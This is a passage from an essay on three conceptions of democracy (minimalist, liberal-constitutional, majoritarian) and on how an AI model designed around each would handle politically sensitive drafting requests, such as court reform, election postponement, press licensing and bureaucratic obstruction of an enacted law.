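A model built on the minimalist conception would refuse to help with election fraud, voter suppression, a coup, or a defeated ruler's plan to stay in office. It would promote accurate information about how, when and where to vote, even unprompted. It would treat courts, media law and economic policy as contested, except where they determine whether voters can remove the government.

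That exception affects the court bill. Przeworski calls judges guardians of democracy in the minimalist sense, because they make sure governments follow election rules. The model could draft a bill ending judicial review of taxes or policing and still object to a clause that stops judges from striking down a rigged electoral law. The requested bill covers all laws, so the model would have to raise this objection itself.

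A strict minimalist has little reason to stop the individually tailored campaign messages, as long as they don't mislead people about voting itself. Schumpeter treated the manufacture of public opinion as an ordinary part of politics and criticized the older theory for ignoring it.

OpenAI's safeguards for the 2026 elections mostly fit this conception, because they protect the process of voting and counting. The company prohibits election interference, attempts to discourage voting and deception about where AI-generated content comes from. ChatGPT gives voting information and, once the polls close in the United States and Brazil, live vote counts from the Associated Press. The company has offered US voting-system makers and state election authorities free access to models that can find weaknesses in their software. It also responds to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons,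 so that nobody mistakes them for photographs.

OpenAI goes further than a minimalist would by banning campaign messaging at scale even when the messages are true, though campaigns may use its tools for briefings, translation and everyday writing. The policy's match with minimalism is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of democracy than it looks, because a policy about elections will concentrate on elections.

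### A plan to postpone an election

The loser in Przeworski's argument is waiting for the next election. In the numerical example, if the government cancels all future elections but still leaves the loser 30 units a term, obeying is worth 150 to the loser, less than the 190 from fighting. In 1992, Algeria's rulers called off the second round of a parliamentary election because Islamists seemed likely to win, and a civil war followed. Those who defended the decision feared that the winners would never hold another vote. But a minimalist can hardly accept cancelling one election because later ones might be cancelled, at least not on the word of the people about to be voted out.

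So the model should refuse by default. But a flat ban on helping to postpone elections would be too strict, because it would rule out what Britain did in the Second World War. A general election was due by late 1940. Parliament extended its own term a year at a time from 1940 through 1944. With bombing and millions of people away in the armed forces, a normal contest would have been very difficult. The main parties had joined a coalition government and agreed to the delay, each extension lapsed unless Parliament renewed it, and members of Parliament could still bring the government down. Britain voted in July 1945, soon after Germany's defeat, and Winston Churchill lost and left office.

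Legality alone doesn't explain why the British delay seems acceptable. India's parliament also lawfully extended its term in 1976, during the emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had declared the year before. *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, 2026) reports that her government jailed 676 opposition politicians in the first 24 hours of the emergency and censored the press. The British delay left the opposition able to compete when voting resumed, whereas the Indian government was using the extra time to disable its opposition. Gandhi eventually held an election in March 1977 and lost.

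A minimalist model could therefore help with a postponement if the law allows it, the emergency really prevents a proper vote, the delay ends on a fixed date unless a freely sitting parliament renews it, and the opposition remains free. It would help an election commission draft a six-month delay after an invasion, with the end date written in. It would refuse a presidential aide who wants to wait until the polls improve. A model that can search the news should be able to confirm an invasion. It would be much harder to establish whether the opposition agreed freely, so the model would have to be suspicious of what a government tells it about that.

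### Elections on a tilted field

The main objection is that rulers have learned to hold elections on schedule while making sure they rarely lose. Schedler (2002), in *The Menu of Manipulation*, calls this electoral authoritarianism. The paper describes democratic choice as a chain of seven links. Elected offices must carry real power, parties must be free to form, and voters must be able to learn about the parties. All adults must have the vote and be able to cast it without threats or bribes. Officials must count the votes honestly, and the winners must take office and serve out their terms. Breaking any one link makes the election undemocratic, which Schedler compares to multiplying by zero, so even a perfect count cannot make up for banning the main opposition party.

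Levitsky and Way focus on regimes where the opposition can run, and occasionally win, but the government abuses the state to stay ahead. They counted 33 such regimes in 1995 and describe the competition as "real but unfair". They therefore add a reasonably level playing field to the procedural minimum. *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (Way and Levitsky 2010) points out that governments often don't need fraud, because an opposition party without money or access to the media can wither between elections.

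Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 to 2026, shows how ordinary the individual steps can look. According to Levitsky and colleagues, his government used its control of licenses and public contracts to persuade the owner of Origo, the country's most-read news site, to fire the editor and later put the site up for sale. A company with ties to Orbán bought it, and the critical coverage stopped. Orbán loyalists came to own more than 500 other news outlets. None of this required forging ballots, so a model that looked only for fraud would have helped with the contract terms, the licensing decision and the purchase.

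Minimalists have two replies. The first is that politics is never fair. Schumpeter deliberately allowed for "unfair" and even "fraudulent" competition in his definition, because no actual country would meet one that excluded them. Levitsky and Way themselves accept that incumbents have some advantage in every democracy, and Schedler accepts that the border between democracy and authoritarianism is unclear. A model told to protect a level playing field would have to decide how much advantage is too much, and might start treating routine patronage as dictatorship.

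The other reply is that these rulers do lose elections. Law and Justice lost power in Poland in 2023. In Hungary's April 2026 election, Orbán's party fell to 36.7 percent of the vote and 52 seats, while Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3 percent and 141 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the campaign group D-Hub. Przeworski, speaking to Selcuk Gultasli after that election in *Professor Przeworski*, took both defeats as evidence that entrenchment is neither complete nor irreversible. He also conceded that the opposition in Venezuela and Turkey may have recognized the danger too late. People who resist early look undemocratic because the government has just won an election. By the time its intentions are clear, it may be too strong.

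The Hungarian result is consistent with Levitsky and Way's definition, which already allows the opposition to win. But it doesn't make sixteen years of a tilted field harmless. Przeworski's inequality suggests why peace is not a sufficient test. In the earlier example, the loser with a 10 percent chance preferred to fight. If the government takes 60 units a term instead of 70, accepting defeat is worth 208, and the loser stays quiet. A careful ruler can therefore rig the contest and still keep the peace. A minimalist who cares only about avoiding bloodshed has no objection to this, but one who, like Popper, wants voters to be able to remove bad rulers does.

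The second kind of minimalist could have the model refuse requests that turn state power against the opposition's ability to compete, such as a plan to audit only the donors of rival parties. This rule would add modestly to the ban on fraud and leave general media and tax law contested. It would cover the audit plan because the target is explicit, but probably not the sale of Origo, which a user could present as a routine acquisition.

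## The liberal-constitutional conception: protect rights, courts and limits on power

A minimalist model protects the press because voters who hear only from the government can't judge whether to remove it. Suppose a government wins two free elections and, as it promised, bans a tiny religious sect from worshipping. A minimalist may find the ban cruel but will still call the country democratic, since the ban does nothing to keep the government in office. On the liberal-constitutional conception, the ban makes the country less democratic. Defenders of this conception have to explain how a policy that most voters wanted can do that.

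### Rights as conditions of democracy

Many American lawyers concede that a bill of rights is undemocratic and defend it because democracy isn't the only thing that matters. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that these lawyers had misunderstood democracy and conceded too much. Democracy is also how a community decides which other values to respect, so anyone who overrides it for the sake of rights seems to prefer the judgment of an elite.

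Democracy is a collective action, and Dworkin distinguishes two kinds. Statistical action is the sum of what people do separately, as when currency traders drive up the price of the yen. An orchestra's performance is communal action, because each musician means to contribute to it and shares in its success or failure. On the statistical reading of democracy, "the people decided" means that more of them voted one way than the other. On the communal reading, the people govern as a group that includes those who lost the vote. In *Is Democracy Possible Here?* (2006), Dworkin calls this a partnership, in which members can be outvoted but are still owed respect and reasons by the others.

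People belong to such a group only under certain conditions. Nobody is a member of the Berlin orchestra if it never lets them play. Dworkin names three conditions for citizens:

- Participation: every citizen has a part in political decisions, and no rule may shrink that part because officials think the citizen worth less. This requires free speech as well as equal votes.
- Stake: decisions must show equal concern for everyone's interests. If a majority takes everything for itself and cares nothing for a racial minority, Dworkin says the country isn't an unjust democracy but no democracy at all.
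- Independence: citizens share responsibility for what their government does, but each judges for himself whether it did right. The government may try to persuade them but may not dictate their convictions.

The ban on the sect fails the condition of independence because the sect's members cannot regard the government's decisions as partly their own when it denies their capacity to judge for themselves. Freedom of worship is then a condition of democracy, much like the rules about who may vote. Few people think those rules are undemocratic just because this year's majority can't change them.

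Dworkin also doubted that majority rule is as well justified as people assume. He thought a vote was a good way to choose between a baseball stadium and an ice rink, because the right answer depends on what people want, but no evidence about whether capital punishment is right or whether someone has a right against the majority. He also rejected the remaining argument for majority rule, that it gives everyone equal power. A dictator's subjects have equal power too, since they all have none, while elected officials always have more power than their voters, and equal influence would require that nobody be more persuasive than anyone else.

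The condition about stake is the most vulnerable part of the theory. If democracy requires equal concern, every injustice might count as undemocratic, and "undemocratic" would then add nothing to "unjust". Dworkin answers that a law need only be one that people could defend in good faith as showing equal concern. He thought utilitarian policies were often unjust, but a country that sincerely followed them would still meet the condition. An AI model could use this standard, which is far more lenient than asking whether a law is just.

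### Constitutional essentials

The philosopher John Rawls arrived at similar protections but was franker about what citizens give up for them. *A Theory of Justice* holds that the rights secured by justice are "not subject to political bargaining". Pomona College's course handout *Rawls on liberty* (2006) quotes his admission that a bill of rights gives citizens a less extensive freedom of participation. He accepts this loss only for the sake of greater and more secure liberty, never for economic gain. Dworkin would say that the bill of rights takes nothing from democracy. A model following either theory would refuse to draft the ban on worship, but only one following Rawls would acknowledge to the government that the majority was giving up some freedom of participation.

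Rawls called the most urgent matters constitutional essentials. *Constitution and constitutional essentials* (Reidy, 2015) defines these as the familiar basic rights and the general structure of government and the political process, whether or not the constitution is written. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) holds that on these matters officials must offer reasons they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn Michael Servetus as a heretic don't meet this standard, because Servetus could understand them but couldn't be expected to accept them as Calvin's equal.

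Rawls expected reasonable people to hold a family of views about rights, not to settle on one theory. These views share a list of basic liberties and give them priority over the general good, but balance those liberties differently. For example, two people who both support freedom of religion and the separation of church and state may disagree about whether church schools can receive public money.

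Rawls thought that the US Supreme Court should refuse to recognize an amendment repealing the core freedoms of the Bill of Rights, even if it was properly ratified, as Kelbley (2004) discusses in *Are There Limits to Constitutional Change?*. Many legal scholars disagree. If Rawls is right, a model should not help with a request just because it is lawful.

### Ely, between elections and rights

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, wanted a smaller role for courts. He argued in 1980 that judges should step in when the political process breaks down. This happens when those in power stay there by "choking off the channels of political change", or when everyone has a vote but the majority's representatives, out of hostility, deny a minority the protection they give everybody else. Katyal (2022) recounts in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that Ely's theory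 grew out of a footnote to a 1938 Supreme Court decision. The Court would generally trust legislatures on economic regulation but might look more closely at laws affected by prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities".

A minimalist could share Ely's concern with the channels of political change. According to *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law* (McLoughlin, 2009), this concern has had the most influence in election law. Ely's concern with minorities goes beyond minimalism, because a despised group can suffer badly without any change in who can win the next election.

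Ely's theory still protects far fewer rights than Dworkin's. Ely denied that democracy requires a right to abortion or to gay sex, since the people who want those rights may have lost in a fair political process. He also conceded that his approach does not justify every clause in the Bill of Rights, and Dworkin counts religious freedom among the rights it fails to justify. Under Ely's theory, the sect's protection would depend on why the majority banned its worship, whereas Dworkin considers the ban wrong whatever the motive. A model built on Ely's theory would refuse to help entrench a government or persecute a minority, but would help with most other laws.

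Katyal extends Ely's theory to the software governments use to make decisions about people. Minorities can be missing from the data used to train such software, much as they can lack a voice in a legislature. Software trained on past decisions also tends to repeat those decisions. In West Virginia, a company's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid support from $130,000 to $72,000, and a court found that nobody could tell what standards the algorithm applied. In Houston, teachers successfully challenged a scoring system that had led to twelve dismissals with little explanation.

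Katyal's comparison with majority rule is loose, because nobody votes on a data set and an error in one may not reflect anyone's hostility. The remedies are still sensible, and they are the same ones an editor needs after losing a license to publish: review by someone separate from the system that made the decision, reasons for the decision, and a real chance to challenge it.

### What the model would do

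A model built on the liberal-constitutional conception would refuse to help weaken courts, a free press, opposition parties or minority rights, even if an elected government asked and every step was lawful. For example, it would not draft a rule letting the justice minister choose which judges hear cases about the minister's own party.

The model would promote the rule of law and oversight without being asked. If a ministry asked it for an emergency-powers bill, the model would include an expiry date and court review. If a welfare agency wanted help automating its decisions, the model would suggest written reasons and an appeal to a person.

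An AI that followed this conception would treat how to balance rights as contested, but not whether rights bind the government. It would present both sides on whether public money should fund church schools, or on when a politician's privacy should give way to reporting. It would say yes if asked whether members of an unpopular faith should be allowed to worship at all.

### A law requiring the press to hold licenses

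A licensing requirement alone isn't enough reason for an AI to refuse to help. Britain licenses television and radio stations, and few people think this makes it less democratic, though newspapers in England have needed no license since 1695. Some restrictions on political media are also compatible with democracy. Dworkin wanted to ban political advertisements on television during election campaigns and instead give parties free airtime in slots of at least three minutes, with a politician speaking for at least two. His proposals would bind every party equally and punish nobody for an opinion, though he expected the US Supreme Court to strike down most of them.

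Suppose the information minister of an elected government asks for a law requiring every newspaper and news site to renew a license each year. The minister could refuse any outlet that "harms national unity" without giving a reason. Appeals would go to a board that the minister appoints, and the outlet would stay closed until the board ruled.

The model should refuse to write this, mainly because the law lets officials silence an outlet for what it publishes about them. The other provisions make that power harder to check. An editor who isn't given reasons can't show that the minister acted from spite. If the outlet has to close during the appeal, it stays silenced through the election even if the editor eventually wins.

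Different details would make the same request acceptable:

| Feature | The model would help | The model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator that ministers cannot instruct or dismiss | The minister, or the minister's appointees |
| Grounds for denial | Fixed formal requirements, such as naming the owner | The outlet's opinions, or a vague standard that could cover them |
| Reasons and appeal | Written reasons and an independent court | No reasons, or an appeal to the body that denied the license |
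| During an appeal | The outlet keeps publishing | The outlet closes |
| Who needs a license | All outlets of the same kind, on the same terms | A category drawn to catch mainly critics |

Many real bills would have features from both columns. A bill might create an independent regulator but let it suspend a station that a court has twice found guilty of inciting violence. People who value both speech and safety disagree about such a power, so the model should draft the bill and explain the objections. The model can also help with only part of a request. For example, it could decline to write the "national unity" clause and offer a simple register of owners, which would be enough for a minister who only wanted to know who owns the newspapers.

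The table covers only the text of a law, and a government intent on capturing the press can write a good text. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), illustrates the problem by tracing six AI systems, mostly for surveillance and policing, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian practices. One characteristic the paper looks for is "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures that nobody really enforces. In some systems, a human was supposed to check the machine's output, but users complied so weakly that the check had little effect.

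Sania and colleagues selected systems that already fitted a framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism, so we can't tell from their study how common these features are, and they did not examine press laws. The study is still a reason for a model not to be less careful just because a request comes from an established democracy, and not to accept an appeals board as a safeguard just because the bill mentions one. The regulator's past behavior is better evidence. A model with access to the news could look up whether the regulator has ever ruled against the government, and whether the outlets that lost their licenses were mostly critical of the government.

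Later requests may reveal more than the bill did. If the ministry asks for a list, ranked by readership, of licenses it could revoke before the election, its purpose is fairly plain. But the model will miss the purpose of less obvious requests, such as one to review the public contracts of a company like Origo's owner.

### Whose institutions?

Dworkin, Rawls and Ely all wrote largely about the US Constitution, and a model that follows them might treat American institutions as the definition of democracy. Other countries also have constitutional review. The philosopher Christopher Zurn checked 69 established constitutional democracies to support the claim that constitutional courts are independent of democratic control and can strike down laws. But Britain has no such court, and countries also disagree about libel, hate speech and who may own a television station.

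Dworkin's conception draws on American examples, but it doesn't require judicial review, as Boston Review's article on *Between Facts and Norms* points out. It requires that citizens actually have the rights, and a parliament with strong habits of restraint might protect them as well as a court. A model's assessment of a country should therefore depend on whether anything still protects an editor from the minister, not on whether the country has a supreme court.

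Dworkin's account of human rights suggests how a model could allow for national differences. Some acts, such as torture, are incompatible with human dignity everywhere, but countries may reasonably differ about what else dignity requires, for instance in a criminal trial. A government also violates rights when it withholds its own country's settled protections from particular people, as the United States did, in Dworkin's view, when it detained terrorism suspects without trial. Similarly, a model could treat it as legitimate for some countries to regulate newspapers more tightly than others, but object when a government takes the usual right of appeal away from one group's newspapers.

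This works less well when a government removes a protection from everyone. If the model always objects, its standard would let countries add checks on their governments but never remove one, however badly it works. Rawls accepted that restriction for core freedoms, but it is much harder to accept for a particular press council or court's powers. The court bill is therefore a more difficult case for this conception than it first appears.

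### Which rights are fundamental?

Someone also has to decide which rights a majority may not restrict. Rawls admitted in a lecture (Tanner Lectures website, 2024) that his original theory had no satisfactory criterion for specifying the basic liberties and adjusting them to one another. He tried to supply one, but his readers still disagree about particular rights.

Dworkin argued that a ban on abortion from conception burdens women so heavily that it threatens their equal stake in the community, and that it lets the majority make a moral decision that belongs to each woman. On that view, democratic considerations supported *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion in the United States until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Przeworski, by contrast, regards Poland's abortion restrictions as the kind of policy an elected government may choose. An AI model that fully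 adopted Dworkin's view might refuse to draft such a law, and many voters would reasonably see the refusal as a company taking sides.

Dworkin denied that he was winning the argument by definition. He replied that opponents of liberal tolerance can reject his conception of democracy and keep the statistical one, so his definition only moves the dispute to a larger question. That is a fair reply from a philosopher whose readers can disagree with him, but it is less reassuring when a developer builds the definition into a model, because users never get to choose between the conceptions.

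Doerfler and Moyn (2022) raise a related problem for Ely in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*. Ely trusted judges to police the political process because life tenure leaves them little to gain from rigging it. Doerfler and Moyn reply that judges have ideologies as well as interests, and that people disagree along ideological lines about which arrangements are more democratic. The same applies to a language model, which doesn't run for office but may still favor one side because of its training.

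The best response is for the model to refuse far fewer requests than Dworkin would object to. It could insist on the liberties shared by all the views Rawls considers reasonable, and otherwise apply the good-faith standard. On abortion, where many people sincerely believe they are protecting a life, it would draft the bill and describe the objections. It would still refuse to help ban the sect or close newspapers for criticizing the minister. The model could also consider how a bill came about. *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy* faults Dworkin for considering only voting and overlooking the democratic value of lawmaking by a representative assembly. A restriction that a parliament has debated openly deserves more benefit of the doubt than a minister's decree.

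A refusal also does less than a court's veto, because the government can ask its own lawyers to write the law. The difference is smaller if nearly every ministry drafts with the same two or three models. Courts at least hear arguments and publish reasons. If developers want models to guard rights in a similar way, Katyal's remedies seem a reasonable minimum for them too: the model should explain its refusal, and the official should be able to take the dispute to someone other than the model. Even then, people whom nobody elected would make the final decision. Jeremy Waldron makes the same complaint about judges, although he accepts in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that there can be no democracy without individual rights.

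## The majoritarian conception: the elected majority has the last word

Suppose a parliament passes an abortion law after a long public argument. Some citizens think it violates women's rights and others think it fails to protect the unborn, but both sides take rights seriously. On the liberal-constitutional conception, a court may have to settle the matter. Majoritarians reply that this only replaces the votes of several hundred elected representatives with those of a few judges. They hold that no unelected body, whether a court or an AI company, should have the last word.

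### Waldron's case against judicial review

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has made the best-known argument for this position. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to courts that can refuse to apply a statute because they think it violates rights. He doesn't object to courts that stop officials from exceeding their legal powers. He claims that his argument holds only in a society that meets four conditions:

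- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well. All adults can vote in fair and regular elections, and the legislature debates bills thoroughly and corrects serious inequalities in representation.
- Its courts also work reasonably well and are politically independent.
- Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights.
- They still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

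People who value free speech can disagree about whether it protects racist abuse. A bill of rights rarely ends such disputes, because its drafters chose words vague enough for both sides to accept. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights doesn't end them either, because people disagree about what violates rights. Society needs a procedure for deciding, and Waldron asks which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer and which is fairer to the people who must live with the result.

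He finds that courts have no clear advantage in reaching right answers. Advocacy groups often choose the plaintiffs in major cases to represent a general issue, which weakens the claim that judges see how a law affects a real person. The reasons judges give mostly concern precedent and the interpretation of old texts. The US Supreme Court's roughly fifty-page opinion in *Roe v. Wade* has only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights. When the British House of Commons debated a bill to liberalize abortion in 1966, members' discussion of the fetus, the predicament of pregnant women and the role of the law filled about a hundred printed pages. Even opponents of the bill, who were losing, praised the debate.

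This is a single debate in which the parties let their members vote as they liked, so it shows that a legislature can reason well about rights, but not that legislatures usually do. Waldron is more convincing when he argues that courts can violate rights themselves, though people often assume that a court can at worst fail to protect them. American courts struck down about 170 labor laws between 1880 and 1935, and if workers had a right to the protections in those laws, the courts violated it.

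On fairness, Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these particular people should decide, and why those who agreed with her didn't count for more. A legislature has decent answers, since she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all count equally. The US Supreme Court's answers are much weaker, and Waldron calls final review by such a court "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement". Elected politicians appoint the nine justices, but voters can't remove them. The justices also decide by majority, five to four if necessary, but they represent nobody, so they can't claim an equal vote on anyone's behalf.

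The usual objection is that a majority can tyrannize a minority. Waldron answers by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. A man who votes for abortion rights and loses has not been oppressed. The danger arises when the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. On abortion they mostly don't coincide, because there are women and men on both sides. Waldron can accept Dworkin's claim that majority rule is legitimate only among people who respect one another's rights, provided this means making a sincere effort to respect them, since no society has ever got everyone's rights right.

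Waldron's argument doesn't apply when elections are badly compromised or the majority is prejudiced against an isolated group. A majority that bans a tiny sect's worship out of hostility is not disagreeing in good faith about religious freedom, so he doesn't defend the ban. But that doesn't mean a court should decide, since judges may share the prejudice. Judicial review helps most when elites sympathize with the minority more than ordinary people do, because judges can act on that sympathy without fear of losing an election. If ordinary people are more sympathetic than elites, elections may protect the minority better. Legislators may also behave less responsibly when they expect courts to correct them.

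The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that people disagree about procedures too. If disagreement about abortion is a reason to look for a fair procedure to settle it, disagreement about judicial review seems to be a reason to look for another procedure to settle that. Waldron replies that a society has to adopt some procedure and can't avoid weighing what makes one fair. That is reasonable, but majority rule is still one of the disputed positions, so a developer who builds it into a model is taking a side.

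### Parliaments without a judicial veto

Waldron argues only that courts are no better than legislatures at protecting rights. Bellamy's *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) argues that competitive elections and majority rule protect rights better than courts do. Parties have an incentive to treat citizens with equal concern because they need votes. Judges answer to no voters, so Bellamy considers judicial review a form of arbitrary rule. Parties have the least incentive to show equal concern for groups so small or disliked that no party needs their votes.

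Britain and New Zealand come close to what both writers recommend. Under parliamentary sovereignty, courts must apply a statute even if they think it violates rights. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it stays in force unless ministers or Parliament change it. In New Zealand, the attorney general must tell Parliament when a bill seems inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights. Waldron respects the case for these arrangements because they alert legislators to a problem without overruling them.

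Canada's courts can refuse to apply a statute, but legislators can prevent this by declaring that the statute operates "notwithstanding" certain rights. Waldron dislikes this wording because legislators who merely understand a right differently from the judges have to present themselves as overriding it.

Even these countries do not clearly meet his conditions. He suspects that New Zealand's single-chamber parliament may have weakened lawmaking so much that his argument does not apply there.

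### Why a bare majority?

A majoritarian also has to explain why just over half of the votes should be enough. The mathematician Kenneth May gave a precise answer for choices between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a definite result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
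- It treats voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- It treats the options alike, so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- It responds to support. Gaining a vote never makes a winning option lose, and it turns a tie into a win.

The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose options A and B get equal votes and the rule picks A. If everyone switches sides, the rule must pick B, because it treats the options alike. But the totals haven't changed, so the rule must still pick A, because it treats voters alike. It can't pick both, so equal votes must produce a tie, and one more vote for either option must break it.

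Now suppose nine legislators vote on ending a constitutional court's power to strike down laws, and the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, or six votes, for the change. If five vote to end the power and four to keep it, the court keeps it. If all nine switched sides, the court would still keep it, so the two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike. Giving the speaker two votes fails because it treats voters unequally, and counting every vote short of unanimity as a tie fails because a change from seven–two to eight–one makes no difference.

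May's theorem doesn't show that favoring one option is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of juries, which rightly favor acquittal. Someone who wants a two-thirds rule for constitutional change can argue that basic rights deserve a similar presumption, but they need a further argument to show that the court's existing powers deserve one too.

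The theorem also covers only two options. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that with three or more, other voting methods meet the conditions too (quoted in Hansen 2009).

### Cycles and the will of the people

With three options, a majority can also lack a stable preference. Suppose three legislators are deciding whether to keep the court's power, let parliament override its rulings, or abolish the power. One of them, Clara, likes the override least, perhaps for Waldron's reason.

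| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keep | Override | Abolish |
| Ben | Override | Abolish | Keep |
| Clara | Abolish | Keep | Override |

Whichever option Anna, Ben and Clara choose, two of them prefer another. Anna and Clara prefer keeping the power to an override, Anna and Ben prefer an override to abolition, and Ben and Clara prefer abolition to keeping the power.

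If they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the outcome. If the first vote is between keeping and overriding, keeping wins and then loses to abolition. If the first vote is between overriding and abolition, overriding wins and then loses to keeping. So whoever sets the agenda can preserve the court's power or end it, and either result will have won a majority vote.

The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that voting often can't reveal a popular will, because there may be none. He called the view that governments must carry out the popular will "populism", and said it fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Riker preferred a more limited role for citizens, centered on elections, which is close to the minimalist conception.

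Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, replies that cycles are too rare, too harmless and too easy to remedy to matter much. He examined the main historical examples, including Riker's account of the American Civil War, and rejected almost all of them. Later election data mostly support him. According to *BallotRank* (2026), a paper proposing a new way to count ranked ballots, 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a candidate who would have beaten every rival one on one. Only about 74 percent of 22,309 online polls had such a winner, but those polls differ substantially from public elections.

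Most of this evidence concerns elections, however, while governments also choose policies. Ingham thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case. If legislators are choosing a single tax rate and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the middle legislator's ideal will beat or tie every alternative. But if they are dividing a budget among three purposes, a majority can almost always find another division it prefers. Similarly, if three people divide a dollar by majority vote, then whatever the split, two of them could both gain by taking from the third. Developers would face the same problem if they tried to train a model on the answers most people prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under a particular probability model, that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows.

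Riker's argument is a serious problem for a leader who claims to speak for a single will of the people. It is a much less serious problem for Waldron, who defends majority voting as a fair way to treat citizens who disagree and doesn't need them to share a will. Courts have the same problem, since nine judges voting on three options can produce a cycle as easily as nine legislators can.

### Orbán's "illiberal" democracy

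Some elected leaders make claims that resemble Waldron's. In July 2014, three months after his coalition kept its two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament, Orbán said that "a democracy does not necessarily have to be liberal" (*Prime Minister Viktor Orbán’s Speech at the 25th Bálványos Summer Free University*, 2014). He said he was building "an illiberal state, a non-liberal state" that would respect freedom and human rights but would not make liberalism its central principle. He also accused prominent non-governmental organizations of being "paid political activists" serving foreign interests, and welcomed a parliamentary committee to monitor foreign influence. In 2019 he defended illiberal democracy again, this time defining it as "Christian liberty", according to BudaPost's *PM Orbán’s annual Tusnádfürdő speech* (2019).

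In his 2014 speech, Orbán mainly argued that liberal democracies would probably fall behind in global competition, and he named Singapore, China, India, Russia and Turkey as the countries analysts admired. An unelected government could promise competitiveness just as well, so this argument does not support majority rule. The speech contains little else that does, although Orbán did present his election victories as a mandate for a new kind of state.

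Waldron would agree that a democracy can do without courts that strike down laws, but his argument otherwise gives Orbán very little support. It requires courts to be independent even if they can't strike down laws. Halmai (2014), in *Illiberal Democracy and Beyond in Hungary*, wrote that the Constitutional Court and other watchdogs still existed but had strongly limited power, and that the country lacked an independent judiciary. Waldron also requires fair elections, but Orbán's allies were coming to dominate the media. The coalition had won its two-thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the party-list vote, so its rule poorly approximated rule by a majority of citizens.

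A majoritarian also objects that Orbán's government put basic rules on pensions, taxation and family policy under laws that later parliaments could change only by a two-thirds vote. A party that does this is not defending majority rule, because it denies the next majority the power it had as a majority itself.

A model can therefore be majoritarian without accepting every elected leader's account of what the majority wants. It doesn't follow that Hungary's Constitutional Court should have had the last word, since a court can't correct a government that has weakened or captured it.

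### Helping an elected government govern

A model built on the majoritarian conception would help an elected government carry out its program, including changes to courts and other institutions, so it would draft the court bill. It might mention that a British-style declaration could replace the power to strike down laws, but it wouldn't press the government to adopt one. If the constitution required a two-thirds vote, the model would draft a constitutional amendment and, if asked, a speech for lowering the threshold. It wouldn't help ministers pretend that the threshold didn't apply, because ministers have no more right than judges to rewrite the rules alone.

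The model would leave disputes about rights to voters. It would draft an abortion bill for either side and explain the objections to each. If a user asked how to fight a new law, it would suggest ways to persuade legislators as well as ways to sue.

The model would also refuse to help unelected bodies block the government, but this rule needs a limit, because read literally it would stop the model from helping a judge write a ruling against the government that the constitution currently allows. Waldron wants societies to stop giving judges this power, which is different from asking judges to ignore the law that gives it to them. A central bank that raises interest rates may also frustrate a government's plans, but parliament can usually change the law that made the bank independent. Refusing makes most sense when these bodies act outside their legal authority.

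A majority's authority depends on fair elections, so the model would still refuse to write the press law that lets a minister close critical newspapers. It is hard to decide when a country meets Waldron's conditions in general. If the model checks only that an election took place, it will help a government like Orbán's with nearly everything. If it examines the courts, the media and the public's commitment to rights before every task, it may refuse about as much as a liberal-constitutional model. A workable compromise is to presume that an elected government is legitimate unless strong public evidence, such as election observers' findings, suggests otherwise, or the request itself would make the next election less fair.

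### A plan to stall the government's program

Suppose a new government promised to end a diesel subsidy, and parliament has passed a law to do so. Senior officials in the energy ministry think the change will ruin small haulage firms. They ask an AI model for a plan to delay it until after the next election by commissioning duplicate studies, sending forms back for trivial corrections and scheduling meetings when key people are away.

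A majoritarian model should refuse. Waldron's imagined citizen could ask these officials why they should decide, and they would have a worse answer than judges do. Nobody gave them authority over whether the subsidy continues. Judges at least announce their decisions and publish reasons, but this plan works only if voters and ministers don't realize that anyone has made a decision. If the officials are right about the haulage firms, they have a reason to warn the minister, but they still have no right to overrule parliament.

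The model can help them do so openly, for example by writing a frank memo about the likely bankruptcies, proposing a realistic timetable, or drafting a request for written instructions. It could also help them run a legally required consultation, even though this takes time, but not help them prolong it just to use up the government's term.

The answer changes if the minister orders the ministry to stop paying the subsidy before parliament has voted. Waldron limits his argument to laws passed by a legislature and accepts that courts may hold executive officials to the law. Officials who keep paying before the vote are carrying out the elected legislature's decision, so the model should help them explain their legal position or take the matter to court. The model therefore needs information about what parliament has decided as well as which side is elected.

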